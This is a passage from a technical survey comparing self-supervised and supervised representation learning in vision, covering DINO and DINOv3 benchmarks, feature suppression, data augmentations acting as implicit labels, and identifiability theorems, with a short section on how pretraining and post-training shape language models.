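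Real networks do not collapse that completely. Hui and colleagues found collapse on the training images in most of their settings, but never on test images. They also pretrained networks to separate odd digits from even ones, or vehicles from animals, saved copies along the way, and fine-tuned each copy to recognise the individual digits or objects. Copies that had collapsed more were less accurate after fine-tuning, so even partial collapse did harm. The networks were small and the labels deliberately coarse, so the experiment probably exaggerates what happens to an encoder trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes.

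Supervised training erases distinctions within a class most in the last layer. In a preliminary experiment by Hui and colleagues, earlier layers collapsed later and less, and *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) shows that the earlier layers of a supervised network can keep distinctions within a class that the final layer has lost. Someone who wants to tell dog breeds apart using a cat-and-dog classifier may therefore do better with the representation from an earlier layer.

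The number of classes matters too. *Revisiting the Critical Factors of Augmentation-Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) compared supervised and self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet, with the labels merged into fewer and fewer classes. Self-supervised pretraining seemed better below 79 classes, and it transferred clearly better when a fifth of the images or fewer were available.

### Why a few labels go a long way

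Self-supervised encoders also bring the members of a class together, although nobody has told them what the classes are. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that they do this only in certain directions. Draw a line between the averages of two classes. The quantity that matters for telling them apart is

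Ṽ = (variance of a class along that line) / (distance between the averages)²

The older measure, V, adds up the variance of both classes in all directions and divides by the squared distance between their averages. Suppose the averages are 4 apart, and each class has a variance of 0.5 along the line between them and of 1 in each of 20 other directions. Then V = 2 × 20.5/16 ≈ 2.6, which suggests that the classes overlap badly. But Ṽ, which uses only the variance along the line, is 0.5/16 ≈ 0.03. Luthra and colleagues prove that a classifier which picks the nearer of two known averages mislabels at most a fraction 4Ṽ of the images, here 12.5 percent.

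Luthra and colleagues trained encoders with four methods (MAE, SimCLR, VICReg and DINOv2) for 1,000 passes over a subset of ImageNet. Ṽ fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while V decreased only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. The classes had become narrow along the directions that separate them but stayed wide in other directions, and a different task can use that remaining variation. They also prove that if Ṽ is small for two unrelated ways of sorting the same images, the two sets of separating directions must be nearly perpendicular. In generated pictures that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size, the directions for these properties became nearly perpendicular during training.

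The 4Ṽ limit assumes that the class averages are known exactly. With only a few labels, they have to be estimated, and variance in the other directions makes the estimates less accurate. The full theorem adds terms that shrink as the number of labels grows, and it requires at least ten labels per class, so it explains success with dozens of labels better than success with five.

Small-scale experiments also favour self-supervision. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) pretrained networks on the same images with and without their labels, then tested them on classes absent from pretraining. Networks trained to predict hidden patches of the images did significantly better than those trained on the labels, which covered 64 classes. The paper's explanation is that supervised training fits the representation too closely to those classes.

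### Outlines that nobody drew

The best-known difference between the two kinds of training appeared in the first DINO model, described in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). DINO used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and mixes information between them. An extra slot collects a summary of the whole image, and the network's attention weights show how much each patch contributes to it. When Caron and colleagues plotted these weights for DINO's last layer, the weights traced the outlines of animals and objects, even though the training had included neither labels nor outlines. Supervised transformers showed the effect much less clearly.

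DINO still trailed supervised training at classifying ImageNet images, the task the labels were made for. With a small transformer, a linear probe on its representations reached 77.0 percent accuracy, against 79.8 percent for the same network trained on the labels.

For several years researchers took the outlines as something that self-supervision gives and labels do not. Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, weakened that view in November 2026. They compared DINO with DeiT-III, a supervised transformer of the same size, and measured how well the attention weights in each layer overlapped with the true outline of the object:

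| Network | Overlap in the last layer | Overlap in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 31.0% | 39.2% |
| DeiT-III, trained on labels | 17.0% | 43.8% |
| DeiT-III after the repair | 40.2% | 46.1% |

By its eighth layer, the supervised network had found the objects slightly better than DINO did at any layer, but it lost them in later layers. Wróbel and colleagues traced much of the loss to the parts of the middle layers that process each patch separately, which added fine-grained variation that did not follow the objects. They retrained only those parts and the final classifier, with a penalty on such variation, for about 1,300 steps of 64 images each, less than a tenth of one pass through ImageNet. The retraining used no outlines. The repair does borrow from self-supervised learning, because the penalty imitates a pattern first seen in DINO. But the information was largely present in the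 supervised network already, and DINO's training kept it in usable form up to the last layer, where most people take their features.

### DINOv3 and frozen features

By August 2025, Meta had a self-supervised encoder that could compete on almost every task. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion weights on a collection built around 1.7 billion web images. They then froze the network and tested it against the strongest encoders trained to match photographs to their captions, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's own PEcore.

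| Test on frozen representations | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | PEcore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every region of a scene (ADE20k, overlap in %) | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Indoor depth (NYUv2, error, lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
| Locating an object without any training (VOC 2007, %) | 66.1 | 20.5 | 14.2 |
| Naming plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021, %) | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs (%) | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |

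The gap is widest on dense tasks, which need an answer for every part of the picture. Models probably learn little about these from captions because people seldom write down details such as how far away a wall is. On ImageNet, models trained on captions or labels kept a small lead. A supervised network with 22 billion weights had scored 89.5 percent, though under a slightly different test procedure.

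Leaving out the labels did not preserve local detail by itself. During training, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but accuracy on dense tasks peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell, because the representation of each patch grew more and more like the summary of the whole image. The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the student with a copy of the teacher saved early in training:

loss = ‖ S·Sᵀ − G·Gᵀ ‖²

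S holds the student's patch representations for one image, and G holds those of the early copy. S·Sᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of patches, so the representations can change as long as their similarities to one another stay the same. Siméoni and colleagues added this term after a million training steps, and results on dense tasks improved within another 10,000.

### The same images with and without captions

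DINOv3 and its rivals differ in size and training images as well as in method, so the table above doesn't show how much the captions matter. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed those differences by training encoders of 1 to 7 billion weights in two ways on the same 2 billion captioned web images. One group learned to match images with captions, as in OpenAI's CLIP, and the other learned from the images alone, using the DINOv2 method. Fan and colleagues then froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model, trained the language model to answer questions about pictures, and ran 16 tests.

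The caption-trained encoders stopped improving at about 3 billion weights. The others kept improving, and from 5 billion weights upwards they had the higher average. At smaller sizes captions were ahead, mainly on reading charts and text. Fan and colleagues suspected the images rather than the missing captions, and retrained the 2-billion-weight encoder on selected parts of the collection, with the same total number of training steps:

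| Encoder with 2 billion weights | Average score | Charts and text |
|---|---|---|
| With captions, all images | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Without captions, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Without captions, only images that contain text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Without captions, only charts and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 |

Selecting the images made up for the missing captions, but it also lowered the score on general questions by about two points. The caption-trained encoder was not trained on the selected images, so the last row does not show that training without captions is better on equal terms.

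Training on captions keeps one advantage even at large scale. The encoder can classify a photograph by comparing it with typed category names, without any labelled examples. Vision-only models cannot do this without a further stage of training with text, which Fan and colleagues list as the main limitation of these models.

Smaller comparisons from 2026 mostly favour self-supervision, with large differences between methods. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), an entry in a contest on labelling outdoor scenes for robots, compared encoders of the same size, trained with the same settings, that differed only in their pretraining. Self-supervised and masked-image methods scored highest, followed by caption-trained encoders, and the best and worst were 4.7 points apart. With a stronger training recipe, a DINOv3 encoder of 840 million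 weights scored 74.7 percent and a supervised network of 3 billion weights scored 66.1 percent, although the two also differ in architecture.

*Multibranch Ensemble Head in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests networks on classifying the growth stages of cucumber plants. A large supervised network scored highest, at 0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a DINOv2 encoder less than a tenth of its size reached 0.978. Self-supervision helped mainly in small and medium-sized networks, the opposite of the pattern Fan and colleagues found when comparing it with training on captions. The cucumber task may be too easy to show differences between large networks.

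The results are less favourable in *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026). With the same network and microscope images, linear probes reached 82.7 percent after one self-supervised method, SwAV, and 43.1 percent after another, DINO. Ordinary supervised training was a strong baseline. Wittscher (2026), in *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision*, reviews 355 articles and notes that changing the settings alone can close a gap between two self-supervised methods. DINO's low score may therefore come from its settings, but a laboratory with a few thousand labelled images would have to search for the right ones, and it can avoid much of that search by training on the labels.

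### How label-free is it?

Siméoni and colleagues write that DINOv3 "learns purely from images", but choosing those images involved a good deal of human judgement. They started with about 17 billion public Instagram pictures, already screened by the platform's moderators. One program took a balanced sample of 1.7 billion, using an earlier encoder, DINOv2, to identify similar pictures. Another searched the pool for images similar to those in selected research datasets. They also added the research datasets themselves, including ImageNet, and drew one training batch in ten from ImageNet alone. They never used ImageNet's labels, but people had picked its photographs to illustrate a list of categories, and the test used the same categories.

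To measure the effect of this selection, the researchers trained the same network on the unselected pool and on their mixture, in shorter runs. With the mixture, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.8 to 87.2 percent, more than twice the difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Accuracy on plant and animal species rose from 70.1 to 87.0 percent, and a score for retrieving pictures of Paris landmarks rose from 63.3 to 85.9.

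Labels can also influence self-supervised training in other ways. Siméoni and colleagues kept their training settings constant so that they could "continue training as long as downstream performance continues to improve", as measured by scores on labelled tests. Fan and colleagues used a model trained on both text and images to find pictures with charts, so language helped to choose the data for their language-free encoder. *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* (2026) uses labels explicitly. It continues DINOv3's training on unlabelled images, while using labels for scene regions and depth to train a second component that designs the self-supervised task. The method counts as self-supervised because only the self-supervised loss changes the encoder's weights, but the labels still influence what the encoder learns.

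Researchers also choose the distortions, so "without labels" describes the loss much better than it describes the whole procedure. Choosing datasets still takes far less work than annotating 1.7 billion pictures, but comparing "labels" with "no labels" partly means comparing two ways of putting human knowledge into the data.

### Who teaches a language model what?

People contribute even more to language models, since they wrote most of the training text. Whether that limits what a model can learn is a separate question. These models go through the two kinds of training in sequence. On the usual account, pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge and post-training shapes how the model uses it.

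The amounts of data involved make it plausible that a language model learns most of its abilities in pretraining. If a company pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then tunes it on 100,000 instructions with 500-token answers, the answers total 50 million tokens, or one for every 200,000 in pretraining. In 2023, Meta researchers tested how little tuning is enough. After pretraining, they tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

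In 2023, researchers at Berkeley tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters liked the results, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. On tests of factual accuracy and problem solving, they improved very little outside the kinds of task they had practised. A 2024 experiment by researchers at Google and the Technion found that models are slow to learn new facts through tuning, and that they make more false statements once they have learned them.

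The account of later training as a change of style fits reasoning less well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and, without showing it any worked examples, rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a program could check. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent.

Training with rewards may still mostly elicit abilities that the pretrained model already has. Later that year, researchers at Tsinghua University let pretrained models attempt each problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. By this measure, the pretrained models did at least as well as the versions trained with rewards, which suggests that the rewards had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. An NVIDIA team disagreed, reporting that after much longer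 training with rewards, their model found solutions that the original did not produce even in many attempts.

So the usual account holds up well for facts, but whether it holds for reasoning depends on what counts as already having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts can, in a sense, already solve it, but it is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the 500 answers is correct.

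## Which features does the training keep, and which does it discard?

A few labels are enough to learn a task only if the encoder has kept the information that task needs. A supervised network keeps what its labels require. Methods that compare two views of one picture, such as SimCLR, BYOL and VICReg, train without a specified task, so it is harder to predict which features they will keep. Two crops of a photograph of a face share the person's expression, but also the lighting, the wallpaper and the quirks of the camera, and agreement on any of these lowers the loss.

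In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised version of these methods. They found that training keeps the features that change least from one view to the next, and that a later task can still be solved to the extent that a weighted sum of those features gives its answer.

### Measuring how stable a feature is

A feature here is any number that a program can compute from a picture, such as a score for how broadly someone is smiling. Shift and rescale it so that over all views its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Its stability is then

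λ = average of f(view 1) · f(view 2), over pairs of views of the same picture

λ is 1 if two views of a picture always get the same value, and 0 if the value on one view is no guide to the value on the other. It is also the share of the feature's variance that comes from the pictures, as opposed to the distortions. Suppose the program recolours faces at random. If the distortions account for a tenth of the variance in the smile score, its λ is 0.9. If they account for 70 percent of the variance in a hair-colour score, its λ is only 0.3. Van Assel and colleagues' linear models, in which joint embedding ranks features by v/(v + s), gave the same ratio.

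To get from single features to a whole encoder, Luthra and colleagues use the two-view operator T. It replaces a feature's value on each view with the feature's average value on the matching views:

(Tf)(x) = average of f(view 2), given that view 1 is x

For certain features, this only shrinks the values by a constant factor λ, so Tf = λf. We call these features ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, from most to least stable. They are uncorrelated, and any other feature is a weighted sum of them.

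The idealised training maximises the total agreement of r features across views. Each feature must have variance 1 and no two may be correlated, which rules out collapse. The maximum is the sum of the r largest λs, and an encoder reaches it only by keeping the r most stable features or mixtures of them. If the λs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and there is room for two features, the encoder drops the third, even if it would have been useful later.

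### How much of an answer survives

Suppose someone later asks a yes-or-no question about the pictures, and the answers +1 and −1 are equally common. Let η(x) be the average answer for views that look like x. If 90 percent of such faces are smiling, η is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Like any feature, η is a weighted sum of the ψs, with weights β₁, β₂ and so on. The captured posterior energy B adds up the squared weights on the features that the encoder kept:

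B = β₁² + β₂² + … + β_r²

B is 1 if the kept features reproduce the answer exactly, and 0 if no weighted sum of them helps predict it. A more complex classifier might still predict the answer when B is 0. B cannot reach 1 when one view does not fully determine the answer. If every face gives only 90 percent certainty, η² is 0.64 everywhere, so B cannot exceed 0.64.

Once labels exist, B is easy to measure because it is the squared length of the average representation of the "+1" pictures. For example, if an encoder has eight features, and the "+1" pictures are smiling faces that average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on three of them and 0 on the rest, then B = 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.90.

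B also determines how tightly the classes cluster along the line between their averages. The two averages lie √B on either side of zero, so the squared distance between them is 4B. The total variance along the line is 1. The gap between the classes accounts for B of that, which leaves an average of 1 − B inside each class. Adding the variances of both classes and dividing by the squared distance gives

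Ṽ = 2(1 − B) / (4B) = (1 − B) / (2B)

This is about 0.06 for B = 0.9, 0.5 for B = 0.5 and 4.5 for B = 0.1.

Now classify new pictures by the nearer class average, with m labelled pictures of each class. Luthra and colleagues prove that

error ≤ (1 − B) + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB)

The term 1 − B is the part of the answer that the encoder lost. The middle term is the error from estimating two averages from m examples, which grows with the number of features. The last term covers the small risk that the estimated averages point the wrong way. With B = 0.9, 8 features and 100 examples per class, the sum is 0.100 + 0.071 + 0.001, or about 0.17. With 10 examples it is 0.82, which is useless as a guarantee because guessing already gives 0.5. A smaller encoder can have a better guarantee with so few examples. Two features with B = 0.8 give 0.33 at 10 examples, although they hold less of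 the answer.

### Forty questions about faces

Luthra and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained two encoders on the faces without these labels, and also used three that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet (a VICReg, a Barlow Twins and an I-JEPA model).

Recoverability varied widely across the 40 attributes. With a moderate number of features, B came close to 1 for the easiest ones, but the average stayed lower. The trained encoders beat an untrained one across a broad range of sizes. Luthra and colleagues also estimated B on half of the images and measured the spread along the class direction on the other half. The formula (1 − B)/(2B) matched the measured spread over more than two orders of magnitude. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula holds for any representation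 with uncorrelated features of variance 1, regardless of how it was trained.

In a more telling test, the researchers found the stable directions using only pairs of distorted, unlabelled faces, without any attributes, and then measured how much of each attribute's B lay in those directions. In the ImageNet-pretrained VICReg encoder, 763 of 2,048 directions passed the cut-off, and in I-JEPA, 263 of 1,280 did. The median discrepancy between B in these directions and B in the full representation was below 0.05 for every ImageNet-pretrained encoder. The agreement was nearly exact for the encoders trained on faces, but this was almost guaranteed because their stable directions spanned almost all of the encoder's output.

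This test also has a gap. It looked for stable directions in the encoder's output, so it shows where the surviving information is, but not that training discarded what the theory predicts it would.

The bound on few-shot errors is tighter than earlier ones. For telling male from female faces, it is 0.49 with one labelled photograph per class and 0.19 with 100. With 100 photographs, the bound from the earlier paper on directional neural collapse is 10.27, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theory still describes only perfect training on unlimited data. For prediction-based methods such as BYOL and I-JEPA, it covers only a simplified version with no slow teacher and no stop-gradient.

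### Distortions as unstated labels

Whether a feature stays the same across views depends on how the program makes the views, which a person decides. Random recolouring teaches an encoder to ignore hair colour but not smiles, which look the same under any tint. The recolouring therefore works like an instruction to keep expressions and disregard hair colour, although nobody labelled the pictures. Luthra and colleagues offer this example as an illustration and did not compare encoders trained with and without recolouring, but other researchers have done so on other pictures.

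*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that ignoring colour generally helps an encoder sort animals into broad kinds but hurts it on many flower and bird categories. Ignoring rotation helps with certain flowers and sometimes hurts with animals. The paper proposes a shared encoder with several output branches, each of which learns to ignore different things, so that the features can be chosen to suit a later task.

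The damage depends partly on how crude the distortion is. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) replaced the usual recolouring with more realistic colour changes. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, the realistic version beat both the usual recolouring and no recolouring. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, it was 5.38 percent better than no recolouring but worse than the usual recolouring, because an encoder can ignore colour there with little loss.

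Specialists have to choose which distortions to use for each kind of data. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on microscope images of cells, leaves out colour changes because they can destroy biologically relevant information about intensity. Moummad (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained networks on images of 4,271 plant species. The usual distortions suited the task poorly, but a set adapted to plants, using knowledge of which differences between leaves matter, nearly closed the gap to training on the species labels.

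Even the CelebA experiment involved a judgement of this kind. When Luthra and colleagues trained their own two encoders on faces, they required each crop to cover at least 20 percent of the photograph, instead of the 8 percent minimum usual for ImageNet, to preserve more of the face.

### Content and style

The idea that distortions define the task has a proof behind it, which is five years older than the work on CelebA. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, suppose that hidden variables produce each picture. Some of these, the content c, never change between two views, and the others, the style s, may change. They then consider an encoder g that minimises

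‖g(view 1) − g(view 2)‖², averaged over pairs, minus the entropy of g

Entropy measures how widely the outputs spread. The proof shows that, at the optimum, g keeps all of the content, possibly in a scrambled form, and none of the style. If g depended on style at all, some pairs would get different outputs, and the agreement term would not reach its minimum. If g left out part of the content, its outputs would be less spread out than they could be. SimCLR's loss approaches the one used in this proof as the number of negatives grows.

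"Content" here means whatever the distortions leave unchanged, including things nobody wants. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that researchers use their own knowledge of the domain to choose distortions, which is arguably a form of weak supervision. They therefore urge care in medical imaging.

Another experiment used rendered scenes, in which one of seven objects (a teapot, a hare, a dragon and so on) stands under a spotlight in front of a coloured background. It trained an encoder with eight output numbers and tested which features of a scene could be recovered from them. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing the object at random gives about 0.14.

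| How the program made the views | Object | Its position | Its colour | Background colour | Its rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned only the background colour, which is easy to compute and nearly always the same in two crops of one scene. Once the program also distorted the colours, the encoder identified the object perfectly. Position and rotation were still partly readable in the last row. One likely reason is that they depend on the object in these scenes, and an encoder that captures content can partly predict any style that depends on it. In a simulation with made-up variables, the score for style rose from 0.07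 to 0.80 when content influenced style.

The table also includes results that contradict the theory. Neither cropping nor recolouring changes which object is in the scene, so the object should count as content in every row, but in three of the four the encoder largely missed it. When the researchers changed the scene itself, by moving the object or changing its hue before rendering, the encoder captured the object with a score of 1.00 every time. Their explanation is that distorting pixels introduces variation that no real scene contains, and the encoder finds regularities in that variation that are easier to use than shape. Karakasis and Saad warn more generally that agreement between two transformed views shows that the transformations agree, and that rich enough transformations can make views agree even when they share nothing concrete.

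### Features that crowd out others

The background colour in the table is a shortcut, a feature that lets the network satisfy the loss without learning harder ones. When a shortcut reduces or prevents the learning of other features, researchers call it feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets to measure this. In one, they added a random number to each photograph as extra colour channels, using the same number for both views. Each additional bit of the number halves the candidates that the network could confuse with the matching view. A few bits were enough to make the network learn less about what was in the photograph, and could stop it from learning this at all. In another dataset, which put two handwritten digits on one canvas, a large digit suppressed a small one.

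This explains why SimCLR does so much worse without recolouring. Two crops of a photograph have similar colours, so the distribution of colours identifies the photograph about as well as the random number does. The encoder can therefore match the crops without learning much about the objects in them.

The random number does not change between views, so its λ is 1, but the identity of an object can also have a λ near 1. The theorem about stable features assumes a gap between the last λ that makes the cut and the next one, so it does not determine which feature the encoder keeps in a tie. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves something similar for the contrastive loss. Under certain assumptions about the features and with an unlimited supply of negatives, the lowest possible loss can be reached both by an encoder that ignores a given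 feature and by one that distinguishes all its values. Better optimisation therefore cannot be relied on to fix the problem.

Lowering the contrastive loss can make an encoder represent some features worse. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on generated images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer mistakes about colour and more about shape and texture. At a high temperature, the encoders represented colour well and the other two features badly. A low temperature, which gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the positive, reversed this pattern. Colour can't distinguish the positive from negatives of the same colour, so the network has to use other features, and representing colour then does less to reduce the loss.

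The choice of negatives also affects which features training keeps. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of sound recordings, reports that the mix of examples in a batch determines which attribute an encoder learns, not just how fast it learns.

The size of the representation also affects which features are kept. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) attributes the kinds of suppression it analyses largely to representations with too few dimensions, poor distortions, or both. In the random-number test, larger representations showed less suppression.

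Several remedies change the loss instead. Robinson and colleagues shift each representation slightly in whatever direction makes the matching task hardest. This in effect subtracts a constant ε from the similarity of the positive pair and adds ε to the similarity of every negative pair. An encoder that relies on one easy feature then has a smaller margin, so it can lower its loss by learning other features. The change reduced feature suppression and improved results on ordinary photographs and medical images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, treat each photograph as its own class and maximise the variance between photographs relative to the variance between views of one photograph. They pretrained a network on a public collection of about 10,000 white blood cells, then fine-tuned it to recognise a rare leukaemia. Their method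 outperformed the self-supervised baselines in all their experiments, though the held-out group had only 24 patients.

These results suggest another reason distortions might help. *Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that they help by preventing one feature from suppressing others. On this view, recolouring helps by making colour unreliable often enough for the network to learn shapes as well, and it would not matter much whether the encoder ends up ignoring colour.

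### Doing without hand-made distortions

In 2020, removing a single distortion, such as recolouring or random rescaling, from methods of this kind lowered their ImageNet accuracy by ten points or more. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) showed that these distortions matter less with more data and longer training. The study trained the DINOv2 method with only fixed-scale crops and hidden patches. Pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet, the network reached 84.0 percent on ImageNet with a linear probe. The best I-JEPA model in the comparison reached 79.3 percent and the MAE 78.0.

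Distortions make the encoder ignore certain differences, and they also give it more varied pictures to learn from. Moutakanni and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by giving both views of a photograph the same recolouring, which kept the pictures as varied as before but gave the encoder no reason to ignore colour. This encoder still scored above 80 percent, somewhat below one trained the usual way, and they conclude that the added variety matters more. The separation was only partial, however. The average similarity between representations of differently distorted copies fell from 0.69 to 0.64, so the encoder trained with shared distortions still ignored most of the differences that the usual one ignored.

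On satellite and medical images, which are unlike the training pictures, the crops-only network did slightly better than the standard one in five of six tests, by up to 2.5 points. Dropping the recolouring did not always help, and a version with rescaled crops lost 4 points on traffic signs. Cropping also relies on the assumption that two parts of one picture have something important in common, which is true of a photograph of a dog but less obviously true of a street scene with forty things in it.

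Using pairs that occur naturally also avoids the need to invent distortions. Karakasis and Saad describe a speaker recorded by a microphone and by sensors on the tongue and lips. Both recordings depend on the sound being spoken and on who is speaking, but the echo of the room affects only the microphone recording. Video supplies an enormous number of such pairs, since neighbouring frames show the same scene a moment apart.

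*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the standard losses discard much of the information about motion. A car at a junction may turn left or right, and the current frame doesn't show which. An encoder that keeps the direction of travel makes the second frame's representation harder to predict, so it can lower its loss by dropping the direction. The paper's method, AdaSSL, computes a variable from both frames, such as one recording that the car turned left, and uses it to help predict the second frame's representation. A penalty limits how much information the variable can hold, because otherwise it could copy the whole representation. On test videos of objects that accelerated at random, AdaSSL kept the acceleration, which the standard methods discarded, and recognised the objects as accurately as they did.

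## Can it recover the hidden causes behind the data?

The acceleration that AdaSSL captured from its test videos is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to produce the data. The researchers had generated the videos, so they could compare the encoder's output with the true acceleration. The true values aren't available for ordinary photographs, so researchers instead try to prove that a certain kind of training, given unlimited data, must recover the true latent variables. Such a proof, which holds up to some stated ambiguity, is called an identifiability result.

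A scene has latent variables z, such as the position and brightness of a lamp, and a process g turns them into a picture x = g(z). The encoder f receives only x. The function h(z) = f(g(z)) therefore maps the true variables to the learned numbers. Ideally h(z) = z, which means the encoder inverts g.

### Why separate pictures are not enough

Suppose the lamp's position z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new variables:

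u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Rotating the cloud of points (z₁, z₂) by 45 degrees gives new variables u₁ and u₂. The cloud is round, so it looks the same after the rotation, and u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A lamp with z = (1, 1) has u = (1.41, 0). A second camera could first turn u back into z and then take the same photograph as the first. A world with variables u and the second camera would produce the same pictures, equally often, as a world with variables z and the first camera. More photographs therefore cannot show whether the basic variables are position and brightness or two mixtures of them.

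The trick also works on a square cloud, which would look different after a turn alone, if one first stretches each variable until it follows a bell curve, then turns the cloud and undoes the stretching. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many functions mix every variable with every other and leave the overall distribution unchanged. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion in 1999. A classical method called independent component analysis can recover non-Gaussian latent variables when the data are only a weighted sum of them, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that this no longer works when g is an arbitrary nonlinear process.

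Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known latent variables, using six methods designed to give each variable its own slot in the representation. How well a model separated the variables depended more on its random starting point and settings than on the method. Nobody could pick out the good models without looking at the true variables, and models that separated the variables better did not need fewer labels on later tasks.

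The theorem covers arbitrary worlds, but real ones may have structure that favours one solution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point and stresses that even infinite data would not be enough without some assumption about the data.

### What a second view adds

Structure over time can remove the ambiguity, and so can paired views of the same scene, which von Kügelgen and colleagues' proof relies on. Interventions that change one variable and leave the others alone also help. Other results restrict g, for example by assuming that each latent variable affects only a few pixels.

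A spiral shows how pairs help. Suppose g rotates each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud around the centre, by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre. The cloud keeps its Gaussian distribution, but the two variables are scrambled. An encoder that copies its input would therefore satisfy any requirement that its outputs look Gaussian. But if two views have latent states (1, 0) and (1.2, 0), which are 0.2 apart, the spiral rotates them by 180 and 216 degrees and leaves them 0.71 apart. Training that pulls the views together therefore penalises this encoder. If g instead rotated every point by the same angle, the views would stay 0.2 apart, and the rotation could not be detected from either the pairs or the shape of the cloud.

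### The LeJEPA theorem

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that in one kind of world a fixed turn is the only ambiguity left. They make three assumptions about a pair of views with latent states z and z′:

1. The latent variables are independent of one another, and each changes independently of the others.
2. Both views have the same distribution.
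3. Each variable changes by additive noise: z′ᵢ = m(zᵢ) + noise, and the noise does not depend on zᵢ.

For the main theorem they also assume that the latent variables follow standard bell curves and change according to

z′ = ρ·z + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² over all functions h whose outputs form an isotropic Gaussian, which is the condition that SIGReg tries to enforce. For N latent variables and N outputs, the theorem gives

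loss ≥ 2(1 − ρ)·N

and the loss reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder may be any function at all, so the result does not depend on the type of network.

The proof compares how well different features survive from one view to the next. Because each output has variance 1, a low distance between views means a high correlation between them. Take ρ = 0.9 and a single latent variable:

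- The linear feature z has correlation 0.9, by assumption.
- The quadratic feature (z² − 1)/√2 has correlation 0.81. Given z, the average of z′² is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the average of z′² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1), and the feature shrinks by 0.9².
- An even mixture of the two has correlation ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.81 = 0.855. The linear part of one view does not correlate with the quadratic part of the other, so no further terms appear.

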